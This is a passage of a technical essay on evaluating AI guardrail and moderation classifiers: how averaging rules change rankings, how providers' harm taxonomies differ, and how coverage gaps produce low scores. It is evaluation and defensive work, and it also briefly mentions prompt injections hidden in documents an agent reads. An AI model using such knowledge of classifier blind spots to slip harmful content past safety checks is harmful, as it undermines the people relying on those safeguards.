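| Health | 0.822 | 0.738 | 0.215 | 0.344 | 0.723 | 0.574 | 0.220 |
| Harassment | 0.778 | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.840 | 0.287 | 0.186 | 0.229 |
| Profanity | 0.763 | 0.850 | 0.923 | 0.826 | 0.189 | 0.121 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.726 | 0.612 | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.507 | 0.205 | 0.114 |

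EthicalEye, a small toxicity detector, catches 92% of the profanity and 19% of the violence. Of the 14 models, it is the best on profanity and the second worst on violence. GuardReasoner, a language model trained to reason about safety, has almost the opposite profile.

EthicalEye ranks eighth in the published ranking, which uses item-weighted recall, with 0.603. PoliteGuard, a politeness classifier from Intel, is ninth with 0.587, and GuardReasoner is tenth with 0.511. Giving the eight categories equal weight reverses the order of these three, with GuardReasoner at 0.577, PoliteGuard at 0.561 and EthicalEye at 0.542. The other 11 models keep their places, so the top five are the same under both methods.

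GuardReasoner's position is less certain than this suggests. An appendix table lists its overall miss rate as 39.0%, a recall of 0.610, which would put it ahead of EthicalEye under both averages. But its recalls on the four sources combine to about 0.51, which supports the lower recall figure. The reversal between EthicalEye and PoliteGuard holds whichever figure is correct.

The exact category weights behind the published ranking are hard to recover because the paper's category counts must include safe items. The eight counts add up to 78,380, but only 43,393 items are harmful. The weight for suicide and self-harm can still be calculated. All 173 items in that category come from BeaverTails, where every item is harmful, so the category has 0.4% of the weight. A classifier that went from catching all of these items to catching none would lose 0.4 percentage points of overall recall, compared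 with 12.5 points if all eight categories were weighted equally.

A classifier's overall recall depends partly on how many of the harmful test items come from each source. Harsh and colleagues count a RealToxicityPrompts item as harmful if its highest toxicity score is above 0.5, but they also tried other cut-offs. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 leaves 7,562 harmful items from that source and cuts its share of all harmful items from 73% to 39%. EthicalEye's recall on the source rises from 0.71 to about 0.79, and its recall on the other three stays at about 0.31. Yet its overall recall falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and its rank from eighth to twelfth, because the three sources where it has low recall now make up most of the harmful items.

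An equal-category average isn't neutral either, because it depends on how the categories are divided. Harassment, profanity and threats are three of the eight categories here, so abusive language gets three-eighths of the weight. Merging them into one category, with each counting equally within it, would widen GuardReasoner's lead over EthicalEye from 3.5 points to 19. This matters in practice because guardrail benchmarks often use ad hoc lists of risks, as *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out.

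### Should recall decide the ranking?

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a miss more dangerous than a false alarm. That is true for many deployers and justifies giving misses more weight, but a ranking by recall gives false alarms no weight. A program that flagged everything would rank first, with a recall of 1.00. Because 54.7% of the items are harmful, its F1 would be about 0.71, higher than that of eight of the 14 models.

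Ranking the classifiers by recall hides how often they flag safe items, a rate that can be calculated from the published recall and precision. Qwen3Guard, first by recall, flags 46% of the safe items, and Nemotron Safety Guard, second, flags 31%. PoliteGuard flags 59% of the harmful items and 54% of the safe ones, which is barely better than flagging at random. It still ranks above ShieldGemma by recall, although ShieldGemma flags 45% of the harmful items and only 12% of the safe ones.

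On this benchmark, Qwen3Guard raises about 1.8 additional false alarms for each additional harmful item it catches compared with Nemotron. If only 5% of items were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 42. A deployer could still prefer Qwen3Guard at that prevalence, but only if they considered a miss at least 42 or so times as bad as a false alarm.

These false-alarm rates probably overstate what a deployer would see. All the safe items come from RealToxicityPrompts, and 79% of them have a toxicity score between 0.3 and 0.5, so they are mostly borderline text. The benchmark also has no safe questions about suicide, weapons or medicine like those a chatbot's users might ask, so it doesn't measure how often a classifier wrongly flags them.

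The low recall of gpt-oss-safeguard is hard to interpret because it depends partly on the policy text the model received. The paper describes this text only as category-specific policy prompts. It doesn't print the prompts or say whether the model checked each item against one category or all eight. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing a policy in four parts (instructions, definitions, criteria and examples) with a length of roughly 400 to 600 tokens. It also warns that putting several policies in one prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

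A reader can't tell whether a recall of 0.086 on profanity is a failure without the text of the policy the model was given. Artificial Analysis does publish the policy it gave the same model. That policy covers violence, harassment and threats, among other things, but not profanity, so a model that followed it perfectly would not flag ordinary swearing and would have a recall close to zero on profanity.

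### What different ways of averaging reward

Any total for several categories needs a rule for combining them. Four simple ones are:

- the arithmetic mean, which adds the k scores and divides by k
- the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the k-th root
- the harmonic mean, which divides k by the sum of 1/score
- the worst category, which ignores all the others

The geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and the harmonic mean is never higher than the geometric. They are equal only when all the scores are equal, and they move further apart as the scores get more uneven. Applied to the category recalls above, the rules give three different winners:

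| Rule | EthicalEye | PoliteGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-weighted average | **0.603** | 0.587 | 0.511 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.542 | 0.561 | **0.577** |
| Geometric mean | 0.467 | **0.531** | 0.514 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.395 | **0.504** | 0.444 |
| Worst category | 0.186 | **0.344** | 0.189 |

The rule for combining category scores affects where a developer should focus. If a classifier has a recall of 0.95 in one category and 0.30 in another, an extra point of recall in either raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount. A point in the weak category raises the geometric mean about three times as much as a point in the strong one, because the effect of a small gain is proportional to 1/score. For the harmonic mean the effect is proportional to 1/score², so the ratio is about ten. If the overall score is the lowest category score, only gains in the weak category raise it.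 None of these rules weights categories by the seriousness of the harm, so a low score for swearing counts the same as an equally low score for instructions for suicide.

PoliteGuard ranks first in three of the five rows despite being close to useless, which shows the risk of applying such rules to recall alone. A program that flagged a random 59% of all messages would have a recall of about 0.59 in every category. Because the rules reward even scores, it would beat all three models on the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the worst category.

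HiveTrace, a leaderboard for guardrail classifiers, deals with this by including both error rates from the start. It combines scores in three steps:

1. The score for a dataset is the harmonic mean of 1 − false-alarm rate and 1 − miss rate.
2. The score for a group of related datasets is the harmonic mean of the dataset scores.
3. The total is the geometric mean of the group scores.

The first step gives 0 to a program that flags everything if the dataset contains safe items. Applying it to Harsh and colleagues' results would put Nemotron Safety Guard first with 0.73 and move Qwen3Guard from first to seventh with 0.66.

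The later steps also have large effects. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) used the formula to compare their own small guard model with 34 others on 19 groups of datasets. The groups are benchmark families rather than harm categories, but the arithmetic is the same. They publish all 19 group scores for seven of the models, which makes it possible to try other rules for the last step. The numbers in brackets are ranks among the seven.

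| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric (the published total) | Harmonic | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 0.810 (1) | 0.764 (1) | 0.671 (4) | 0.157 (5) |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.790 (2) | 0.726 (6) | 0.586 (7) | 0.108 (7) |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 0.784 (3) | 0.742 (4) | 0.669 (5) | 0.192 (4) |
| SingGuard-2B | 0.777 (4) | 0.755 (2) | 0.728 (1) | 0.394 (2) |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B | 0.769 (5) | 0.720 (7) | 0.620 (6) | 0.135 (6) |
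| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.763 (6) | 0.743 (3) | 0.717 (2) | 0.326 (3) |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 0.758 (7) | 0.738 (5) | 0.713 (3) | 0.401 (1) |

Qwen3Guard ranks second, sixth or last depending on how the group scores are combined. Almost all of this variation comes from one group, RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity benchmark on which it scores 0.108. Without that group, the geometric mean of the other 18 puts Qwen3Guard back in second place and moves SingGuard from second to fifth.

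Some of the evidence behind that group is thin. In one of its four datasets, the English replies, only 26 of the 999 items are safe, so the false-alarm rate there is based on those 26. A poor result on them lowers the group score through the harmonic mean, and the total through the geometric mean. These means are meant to keep a high score from hiding a serious weakness, but they also give a lot of influence to the least reliable measurement.

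The ranking also depends on which groups are included. Three of the 19 groups are the developers' own test sets, which they also used while building their model. Oblakov and colleagues report that HiveTraceGuard-Pro falls from third to fifth without those three. In the full comparison, it leads Shieldstral by 0.7432 to 0.7420, and HiveTrace cautions that small differences in rank may not be statistically significant.

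Multiplying scores also gives specialised tools very low totals. Both sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2, which detects only prompt attacks, get a total of 0.0006 or less. That result is sensible if a buyer wants one classifier for everything, but misleading if they want to add an attack detector to an existing content filter.

The remaining option is to publish a profile, with the recall and false-alarm rate for each category and no total. A profile shows differences that even an equal-category average hides. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) gives average F1 scores over seven categories of 0.556 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 0.545 for the 1-billion version. The larger model is ahead by 0.165 in one category and behind by 0.121 in another. On the public leaderboard GuardBench, ShieldGemma-9B averages 70.85 over six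 datasets and the 1-billion Llama Guard 3 averages 70.78, but on one of the six ShieldGemma-9B scores 61.27 and Llama Guard scores 77.29.

### What voting theory adds

Researchers have studied the general problem of combining several rankings into one for much longer than guardrail classifiers have existed. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark as an election in which each task is a voter and each model a candidate. They apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from 1950 about voting systems. For three or more models, no rule that combines rankings can meet all of these conditions:

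- It works for every possible pattern of rankings.
- No single task dictates the result.
- A model that is ahead on every task is ahead overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

In practice the last condition tends to fail, and adding a model can change how the existing models rank against each other. In an example from the paper, a benchmark ranks models A, B and C on nine tasks and counts how often each model beats another. A and B tie with 10 wins each. Adding a fourth model leaves the order of the first three unchanged on every task, but B now leads A by 19 wins to 16, because B beats the fourth model on all nine tasks and A beats it on six.

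Averaging recall avoids the theorem because an average uses the size of the gaps as well as the order. But it assumes that a point of recall is worth the same in every category, so the original problem remains. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) similarly objects that the mean treats all task scores as the same kind of quantity, and it offers alternatives based on voting rules and users' preferences.

Zhang and Hardt also tested how stable averages are. They imagined replacing some of a task's labels with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order. In the weighting formula, this is the same as giving the task less weight. The more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more these changes could alter the overall ranking. The correlation between the two was 0.96 across seven real benchmarks and three artificial ones. These benchmarks cover language and vision,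 not moderation. But the rankings of guardrail classifiers differ strongly between harm categories, so their overall rankings are likely to be unstable too.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Beyond Arrow*. Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every possible pattern of rankings, but real benchmarks may produce only patterns that can be combined consistently. One sufficient condition is that the models can be ordered along a line so that each criterion ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Ordering each pair of models by which one ranks higher on most criteria then gives a consistent overall ranking. On a language-model benchmark with 57 subjects, they found that the condition held for every subject in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics.

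With three classifiers, this condition means that at least one of them never comes last in any category. EthicalEye, PoliteGuard and GuardReasoner fail it because EthicalEye is last on violence, PoliteGuard on sexual content and GuardReasoner on profanity. Majority voting still produces a consistent ranking. GuardReasoner beats each of the others in five of eight categories, and PoliteGuard beats EthicalEye by four to three with one tie. But this ranking has limited value, since it weights profanity and suicide equally and ignores the size of the gaps between classifiers.

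### When one number is good enough

There is still a serious case for a single score, because anyone choosing a classifier has to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. If a report gives only separate results for each harm category, readers must do this weighing themselves, and they may do it inconsistently or be swayed by whichever result looks most alarming. A published formula for an overall score at least lets others check the weights and argue about them.

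A single score also saves a lot of work. The comparison by Oblakov and colleagues covers 35 models and 19 groups, and the resulting 665 scores are too many to compare sensibly by eye. A total is a reasonable way to cut the 35 candidates to five or six. Its flaws matter less in shortlisting because the final choice can rest on the detailed scores. The main risk is dropping a model that is strong in only a few groups. A buyer can reduce that risk by making the shortlist under two or three different rules.

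An overall score is also useful for tracking versions of one classifier. If the test set, labels and weights stay fixed, a change in the score must come from a change in the classifier or from random variation in its output, so a falling score is a simple warning. A rising score is less reassuring, because gains in a large category can outweigh losses in a small one. Checking results separately for different kinds of prompts allowed Oblakov and colleagues to reject a retrained version that missed 11.6% of disguised harmful requests, up from 9.7%, even though it cut false alarms on a set of innocent but suspicious-looking prompts from 61% to 20%.

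A minimum overall score announced before bids arrive is easy to verify and hard to adjust in favour of a preferred supplier. Common public measures also make it harder for developers to report only the tests that suit them. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate leading language models by March 2024. A buyer can keep the overall threshold and add a minimum for each critical category.

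A single number is fully justified when one classifier beats another in every category, because every reasonable set of weights then ranks them the same way. This is fairly common on recall alone. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard has higher recall than seven of the other 13 models in all eight categories. But when the false-alarm rate is added as a ninth criterion, none of the 14 models beats any other on all nine.

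The other situation is when the weights come from the deployer's needs and the deployer fixes them before seeing the results. The loss formula from the previous section extends to categories. Let π_c be the share of all messages that are harmful in category c, and λ_c the number of false alarms considered as bad as one miss in that category. The average loss per message is then

(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + Σ π_c λ_c (1 − r_c)

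so each category's weight should be proportional to π_c λ_c, how common the harm is multiplied by how bad a miss would be. The number of test items in the category has no place in the formula.

Two invented deployers show how much this can matter. One runs a comment section and, after multiplying frequency by seriousness, gives harassment 40% of the weight, profanity 30%, hate 20% and threats 10%. The other runs a mental-health app and gives suicide and self-harm 50%, health misinformation 30% and violence 20%. With the category recalls from the benchmark, their weighted averages are:

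| Model | Comment section | Mental-health app |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| MD-Judge | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| EthicalEye | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| GuardReasoner | 0.34 | 0.85 |

EthicalEye is unsuitable for the app, but for the comment section it nearly matches Qwen3Guard's recall and raises fewer false alarms on this benchmark (36% against 46%), with 270 million parameters instead of 4 billion. It is eighth in the published ranking, so someone reading only that ranking would probably have overlooked it.

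## Matching providers whose policies cover different harms

Weighting harm categories only helps if the classifiers are built to detect the same harms, and often they aren't. Google's ShieldGemma covers four harm categories, while NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard covers 23, including malware. If a test includes requests for malware, a miss by Nemotron is a failure to detect a harm it was built to detect, while a miss by ShieldGemma only reflects the scope Google documented.

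*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why direct comparison is hard. Test datasets cover different types of harm, they define the same type differently, and most classifiers return only "safe" or "unsafe" rather than a verdict on each type.

### Five lists of harms

The table below matches the categories of five classifiers to ten harms. It uses Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma, Microsoft's category definitions for Azure AI Content Safety, OpenAI's developer guide, Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, and NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025). The number after each name is how many categories the provider lists.

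| Harm | ShieldGemma (4) | Azure (4) | OpenAI (13) | Llama Guard 4 (14) | Nemotron Safety Guard (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Hate speech | Hate | Hate; hate/threatening | Hate | Hate/identity hate |
| Harassment | Harassment | Partly, under violence and self-harm | Harassment; harassment/threatening | Partly, under non-violent crimes | Harassment; threat |
| Suicide and self-harm | Partly, under dangerous content | Self-harm | Self-harm; self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
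| Sexual content | Sexually explicit | Sexual | Sexual | Sexual content | Sexual |
| Sexual content about minors | Not separate | Under sexual | Sexual/minors | Child sexual exploitation | Sexual (minor) |
| Making weapons | Dangerous content | Violence | Illicit/violent | Indiscriminate weapons; non-violent crimes | Guns and illegal weapons |
| Fraud | None | None | Partly, under illicit | Non-violent crimes | Fraud/deception |
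| Malware | None | None | Partly, under illicit | Non-violent crimes | Malware |
| Privacy | None | None | None | Privacy | PII/privacy |
| Profanity | None | Partly, under sexual | None | None | Profanity |

NVIDIA's page lists category names without definitions, so the last column is less certain than the others. Two of NVIDIA's 23 categories, "needs caution" and "other", could match almost anything.

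Providers can categorize the same harm very differently, as they do with suicide and self-harm. OpenAI has three categories: content that promotes or depicts self-harm, statements by someone who intends it, and instructions. Azure, Llama Guard and Nemotron each have one category. Google's ShieldGemma has no separate category. Its policy puts instructions for suicide under "dangerous content", together with firearms, explosives and the promotion of terrorism, and doesn't mention people who say they intend to hurt themselves. A message from someone planning suicide, which may be the most important message in a test for a mental-health app, clearly fits OpenAI's intent category and Azure's self-harm category, but whether it violates ShieldGemma's policy is debatable.

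### Building the mapping

The evaluator first collects each provider's full definitions, including the exceptions, and notes the date and the product version. Coverage can also depend on the type of input and the interface used. Only six of OpenAI's 13 categories apply to images. If a customer sends an image without text, the service returns a score of 0 for the other seven, which looks like a confident "safe" but means that the model did not assess them. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists separate interfaces for the four standard text categories, for categories that customers define themselves, and for AI agents that misuse their tools, so testing the standard text interface does not test the others.

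The next step is to match categories by definition rather than by name. Google's definition of hate speech includes attacks based on age or veteran status. OpenAI's list of protected characteristics includes neither, and OpenAI counts hateful content about unprotected groups as harassment (its example is chess players). An abusive message about army veterans is therefore hate under Google's policy and harassment under OpenAI's. An evaluator who matched the two "hate" categories by name would record a miss for OpenAI even if its service had followed its policy and labelled the message as harassment.

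Providers define "violence" even less uniformly. A newspaper report of a stabbing fits OpenAI's category, which covers any depiction of death, violence or physical injury. Microsoft would also put the report in its violence category, but at the "safe" severity level, which it reserves for journalistic, medical and similar uses. Zeng and colleagues trained ShieldGemma with a taxonomy whose violence category covers shocking or gratuitous content, with exceptions for historical or educational context. They reported results for all the categories they trained on except violence and profanity.

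Many matches will be partial, and evaluators should distinguish two kinds. In the first, the provider's policy covers only some of the items, as with ShieldGemma and suicide. In the second, the policy covers all of them but under a wider label. For example, Azure's "sexual" category includes child grooming, so the service should flag it, but the label won't distinguish it from adult pornography. A wider label matters only if the test scores the category as well as whether the item is safe or unsafe.

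Overlapping definitions cause a related problem. Zeng and colleagues scored each harm separately and treated items from the other harms as benign. GPT-4, which they tested for comparison, labelled 76% of the hate speech items as harassment, and most of those labels would have counted as false alarms. But a racist insult aimed at one person plausibly fits both definitions, so some of those labels are probably defensible under the policy.

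Mapping individual test items is safer than mapping whole categories. For each harmful item, the evaluator records whether each provider's policy clearly covers it, arguably covers it or doesn't cover it, and which labels would be correct. Where the documentation doesn't settle the matter, the evaluator should enter "unknown". Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) marked whatever they couldn't reliably infer as unknown when they mapped existing datasets onto a common scheme in *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*. Ideally, two people do the mapping independently and compare their answers.

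Finally, the evaluator should publish the table, because people can reasonably disagree about some entries. A provider that thinks its policy covers phishing can object only if it can see that the evaluator decided otherwise.

### What to do with harms outside a classifier's coverage

Once the mapping exists, the evaluator still has to decide what to do with items that some classifiers cover and others don't. Suppose a deployer's harmful messages are 40% hate and self-harm and 60% fraud and malware. A narrow classifier covers only hate and self-harm. It catches 90% of those messages and, more or less by accident, 5% of the rest. A broad classifier covers everything and catches 75% of the hate and self-harm and 65% of the fraud and malware. These figures are invented, but the three usual ways of reporting them give very different impressions:

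| Approach | Narrow classifier | Broad classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test only shared categories | Recall 0.90 | Recall 0.75 |
| Test everything the deployer needs | Recall 0.39 | Recall 0.69 |
| Report coverage and recall within it | Covers 40%, recall 0.90 | Covers 100%, recall 0.69 |

Testing only shared categories shows which classifier is better at detecting the harms that both providers say they detect. This favours narrow classifiers, because they are not penalised for the harms they leave out. It also becomes less informative as more providers are compared. In the table of five providers, only hate, sexual content and weapons have a reasonably full match in every column, so most of Nemotron's categories would go untested.

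Testing classifiers on every harm the deployer needs covered shows how much each would catch if it were the only one installed. Every miss counts, even when the provider's policy doesn't cover that harm. This favours broad classifiers, especially those whose categories resemble the test's. Machlovi and colleagues' benchmark has 106 categories, covering emotions, stereotypes and sexism as well as more familiar harms. Their own model, trained on data from the same categories, had an F1 of 0.83 on prompts, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's service and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3. Some of that gap may reflect better detection, but some must come from training on the policy that the test applies.

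Reporting coverage and accuracy separately shows why a classifier misses things. If C is the share of harmful items that its policy covers, overall recall is

R = C × r_in + (1 − C) × r_out

where r_in is recall on covered items and r_out is recall on the others. For the narrow classifier, this is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.39. The deployer can see that the classifier is good at its own job and that adding a fraud detector might be enough. With an overall recall of 0.39 and no breakdown, they would probably just reject it.

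This approach also has a weakness, because coverage depends on what providers write in their documentation. A provider can raise its recall within coverage by deleting a category its classifier detects poorly, or raise its coverage by adding a vague category like "other". Neither change affects R, so publishing R as well makes both easier to spot.

Safe items need the same treatment. If a test treats ordinary swearing as safe, Nemotron may still flag it, correctly under its default policy, which includes profanity, and the evaluator will record a false alarm. If the classifier names the categories it found, the evaluator can ignore flags based only on categories outside the test, which is one reason to record the full output. This isn't possible with a classifier that returns only yes or no.

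### Poly-Guard: low scores with different causes

Kang and colleagues used their Poly-Guard benchmark to test 19 classifiers in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. They collected more than 150 policy documents from platforms, companies, regulators and professional bodies, and used a language model to extract over 400 risk categories and 1,000 specific rules. Other language models with weak safety training then wrote text that breaks each rule, and a further rewriting step produced safe counterparts. The benchmark contains more than 100,000 items, about half of them harmful.

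Two of the project's authors, including the senior author Bo Li, list an affiliation with Virtue AI, an AI security company that also helped fund the work. None of the 19 classifiers is a Virtue AI product, so the ranking doesn't directly favour the company, but it may still benefit from evidence that other companies' guardrails have large gaps.

The gaps in the results are certainly large. These are F1 and recall scores for three of the classifiers, in percent:

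| Classifier | Domain | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Cybersecurity | 59.1 | 46.9 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Code generation | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Streaming platforms | 20.7 | 13.2 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Finance | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | Finance | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | Code generation | 63.8 | 54.6 |

Azure scores zero in finance because the items concern fraud, insider trading, money laundering and similar offences, which fall outside all four of its categories. Omni-moderation likewise scores 0.3 in code generation because the items concern insecure programming patterns and biased code, which none of OpenAI's 13 categories describes.

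In cybersecurity, by contrast, omni-moderation missed 53% of the harmful items at least partly because it failed to detect something that its policy covers. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers advice or instructions for illegal acts, which should include many requests for help with phishing or malware. An older OpenAI model scored 0.8 in cybersecurity on the same test, against 59.1 for omni-moderation. The new category probably accounts for much of that improvement, since OpenAI's earlier public test set, which Zeng and colleagues also used, has eight categories and none for illegal acts. In code generation, where OpenAI added nothing relevant, the score rose only from 0.0 to 0.3.

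Azure's score of 20.7 on streaming platforms reflects both narrow coverage and weak detection. The platforms' rules forbid hate and violence, which Azure covers, but also many things it doesn't. Results by category for another platform, Reddit, give a rough idea of how much each problem contributes. Azure's F1 there is 0.50 in its best category and below 0.04 in nine of the twelve. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma averages only 0.25 on Reddit but reaches 0.85 in one category. WildGuard scores 0.79 in that category, although its average is almost three times ShieldGemma's. Such large differences between categories suggest a narrow policy more than a generally weak detector. But 0.50 is a poor score for Azure's best category, so narrow coverage can't be its only problem.

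Granite Guardian's score of 90.4 in finance shows that a small moderation model can detect these harms. Kang and colleagues suggest that IBM's training focused on the formal language of business. Granite Guardian's 63.8 in code generation is the second-best score of the 19 classifiers, but none of them reached the score of about 67 that a program would get on balanced data by flagging everything. When every classifier does badly in a domain, the most likely reason is that none of the providers designed for it. A buyer who needs to catch insecure code should look for a different kind of tool.

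Kang and colleagues report that on social media the classifiers average 70% precision and 48% recall. They attribute this to a conservative bias, a preference for missing harm over raising false alarms, but some of it is probably due to missing categories. A classifier with no category for a harm will produce the same pattern, because it misses the harmful items and has no reason to flag their safe counterparts.

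They also conclude that newer versions of Llama Guard cover more risks, because the average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 0.29 for the first version to 0.61 for the fourth. But Instagram belongs to Meta, which also makes Llama Guard, and the trend doesn't hold outside social media. Llama Guard 4 scores higher than Llama Guard 2 on all three groups of social media items but lower on the other nine columns of results. On items based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, its F1 is 0.060, against 0.644 for the older version. Llama Guard 4 has a privacy category, so its documentation alone wouldn't have predicted such a low score. Mapping the providers' categories can show where a score of zero is to be expected, but it can't guarantee that a classifier detects the harms its categories list.

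### GuardZoo: recognising harm without naming it

Another option is to combine many taxonomies into one. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined nine datasets into GuardZoo, a benchmark with 32,460 items and 15 harm categories. They first aligned overlapping categories, which left 19, and then merged those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination.

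Translating the old labels would have introduced errors, so the researchers relabelled everything. Three language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each labelled every item as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, listed the categories it violated. The researchers kept the result when all three models gave the same answer on both, which settled 20,133 items. Human annotators decided the other 12,327, or 38%, which shows how hard it is to apply even a single taxonomy consistently. Several labels are also often correct, since 35% of the unsafe items belong to more than one category.

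Mo and colleagues then tested existing classifiers on two tasks, deciding whether an item is unsafe and naming its categories. The score for the second task is an average that gives each category equal weight, calculated on unsafe items only.

| Classifier | F1, safe or unsafe | F1, naming the category |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 69.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 80.2 | 26.6 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 75.6 | 40.8 |
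| Llama Guard 3 (8B), after training on GuardZoo | 90.5 | 68.8 |

Taken at face value, a score of 3.9 means that Llama Guard 3 has almost no ability to identify the kind of harm in an item. A classifier that assigned every item to the same category could score up to 6.7, because it could still score above zero on one of the 15 categories.

Missed harm can explain only part of this. Llama Guard 3's accuracy of 70.0% and its F1 together imply that correctly flagged items made up about 35% of the test. Based on the dataset sizes, unsafe items can't have been much more than 64% of the test, so Llama Guard 3 must have flagged over half of them. If it had also named their categories correctly, its category score would have been around 70.

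Most of the loss therefore comes from naming the category, most likely because Llama Guard 3 answers with codes from Meta's own list. Some of GuardZoo's categories, such as agent safety and mental health crisis, have no clear equivalent in that list, but others do, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and copyright. An F1 of 50 on just those four would have been enough for an average of 13 across all 15. The actual score of 3.9 suggests that even correct answers often failed to match GuardZoo's labels. Readers can't check this because the paper's description of the baselines doesn't explain how Meta's codes were translated into GuardZoo's categories.

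Results after training support the same conclusion. Once trained on GuardZoo's labels, the same model scored 68.8 on categories. That score doesn't isolate the effect of learning the taxonomy, because training also raised the safe-or-unsafe score by about 20 points and taught the model the style of the datasets. The trained model did much worse on two datasets that Mo and colleagues had held back. Its category F1 there, with all labels pooled, was 46.4, compared with 70.4 on new items from familiar datasets and 13.8 before training. Learning the taxonomy clearly helped, but some of what the model learned was specific to its training sources.

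The 3.9 figure is relevant to a deployer who needs GuardZoo's 15 labels and plans to use Llama Guard 3 without adaptation, but it is poor evidence about whether the model can tell hate from self-harm. To test that, an evaluator would first map Meta's codes to GuardZoo's labels, then score only the categories that have a counterpart.

### When the tester writes the policy

When a classifier takes a policy as input, the tester can change which harms it covers. For example, if the test includes fraud, the tester can add fraud to the policy. Testers can also do this with Nemotron Safety Guard, because its 23 categories are a list in its prompt. According to NVIDIA, users can change the list and even add hazards that the model wasn't trained on.

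Zeng and colleagues used this flexibility when they tested ShieldGemma on OpenAI's dataset. They replaced Google's definitions with OpenAI's original ones and combined the results into a single verdict. The 9-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.82, against 0.79 for OpenAI's own service. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, they kept Google's definitions because they considered them close enough to the dataset's definition of toxicity. The paper reports the two results side by side, although ShieldGemma was applying a different policy in each test.

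The same flexibility may explain why ShieldGemma identified GuardZoo's categories so much better than Llama Guard 3, despite having only four of its own. It checks content against one written definition at a time, so a tester can give it each of GuardZoo's 15 categories in turn. The advantage isn't guaranteed, though, since the largest ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored only 16.7.

Giving a classifier the test's labelling rules as its policy may make the comparison unfair, because a fixed classifier relies on a built-in definition of harassment that may differ from the evaluator's. The advantage is real for deployers, who can also write a policy in production, but it does not show that the policy-taking classifier is better at recognising harassment in general. If a classifier has a default policy and also accepts a custom one, as Nemotron 3.5 does, the evaluator can test it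 both ways. The default result is comparable with those of fixed classifiers, and the difference between the two results shows how much the written policy contributes.

A classifier that accepts a policy as input could still ignore it and flag anything that looks generally harmful. Most test sets wouldn't reveal this, because their negative items are harmless. To catch it, Calvi and colleagues tested Shieldstral on a separate taxonomy of 52 narrow categories that don't overlap, and paired each category with a close neighbour. For example, when the question is about physical violence, the item that should get a "no" describes a kidnapping. A classifier that reacts to harm in general would wrongly flag the kidnapping as physical violence.

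A classifier may follow one policy better than another. On a benchmark of custom policies for different organisations, NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3.5 scored 0.72 for a game developer, 0.73 for a public prosecutor, 0.81 for a book publisher and 1.00 for a language-learning service. Letting the model reason before it answered raised the game developer's score to 0.83 but lowered a film producer's from 0.86 to 0.73. The tester's wording of the policy can also change the results, and Google warns that ShieldGemma is highly sensitive to it. A good score under one policy is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier will perform under another, and a deployer with unusual rules needs test items labelled under those rules.

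## Building a category-balanced test set for one task

Few public datasets follow a particular deployer's rules, so a deployer that wants to compare classifiers under its own policy usually has to build a test set or rework existing ones. It has to decide which task the set will test before collecting any examples.

### One task, one set

Content moderation, personal-data detection and prompt-injection detection need different items and different labels. A moderation item needs one verdict for the whole text and usually a category. For personal-data detection, the evaluator marks each span of personal data and counts how many the detector finds, so one long e-mail can produce ten results. The difficult safe items for this task are strings that only look personal, such as an order number with as many digits as a phone number. Prompt injections are often hidden in an e-mail or web page that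 the model reads for the user, so the matching safe items are documents that contain harmless instructions. One example is an e-mail in which a colleague asks for a reply by Friday.

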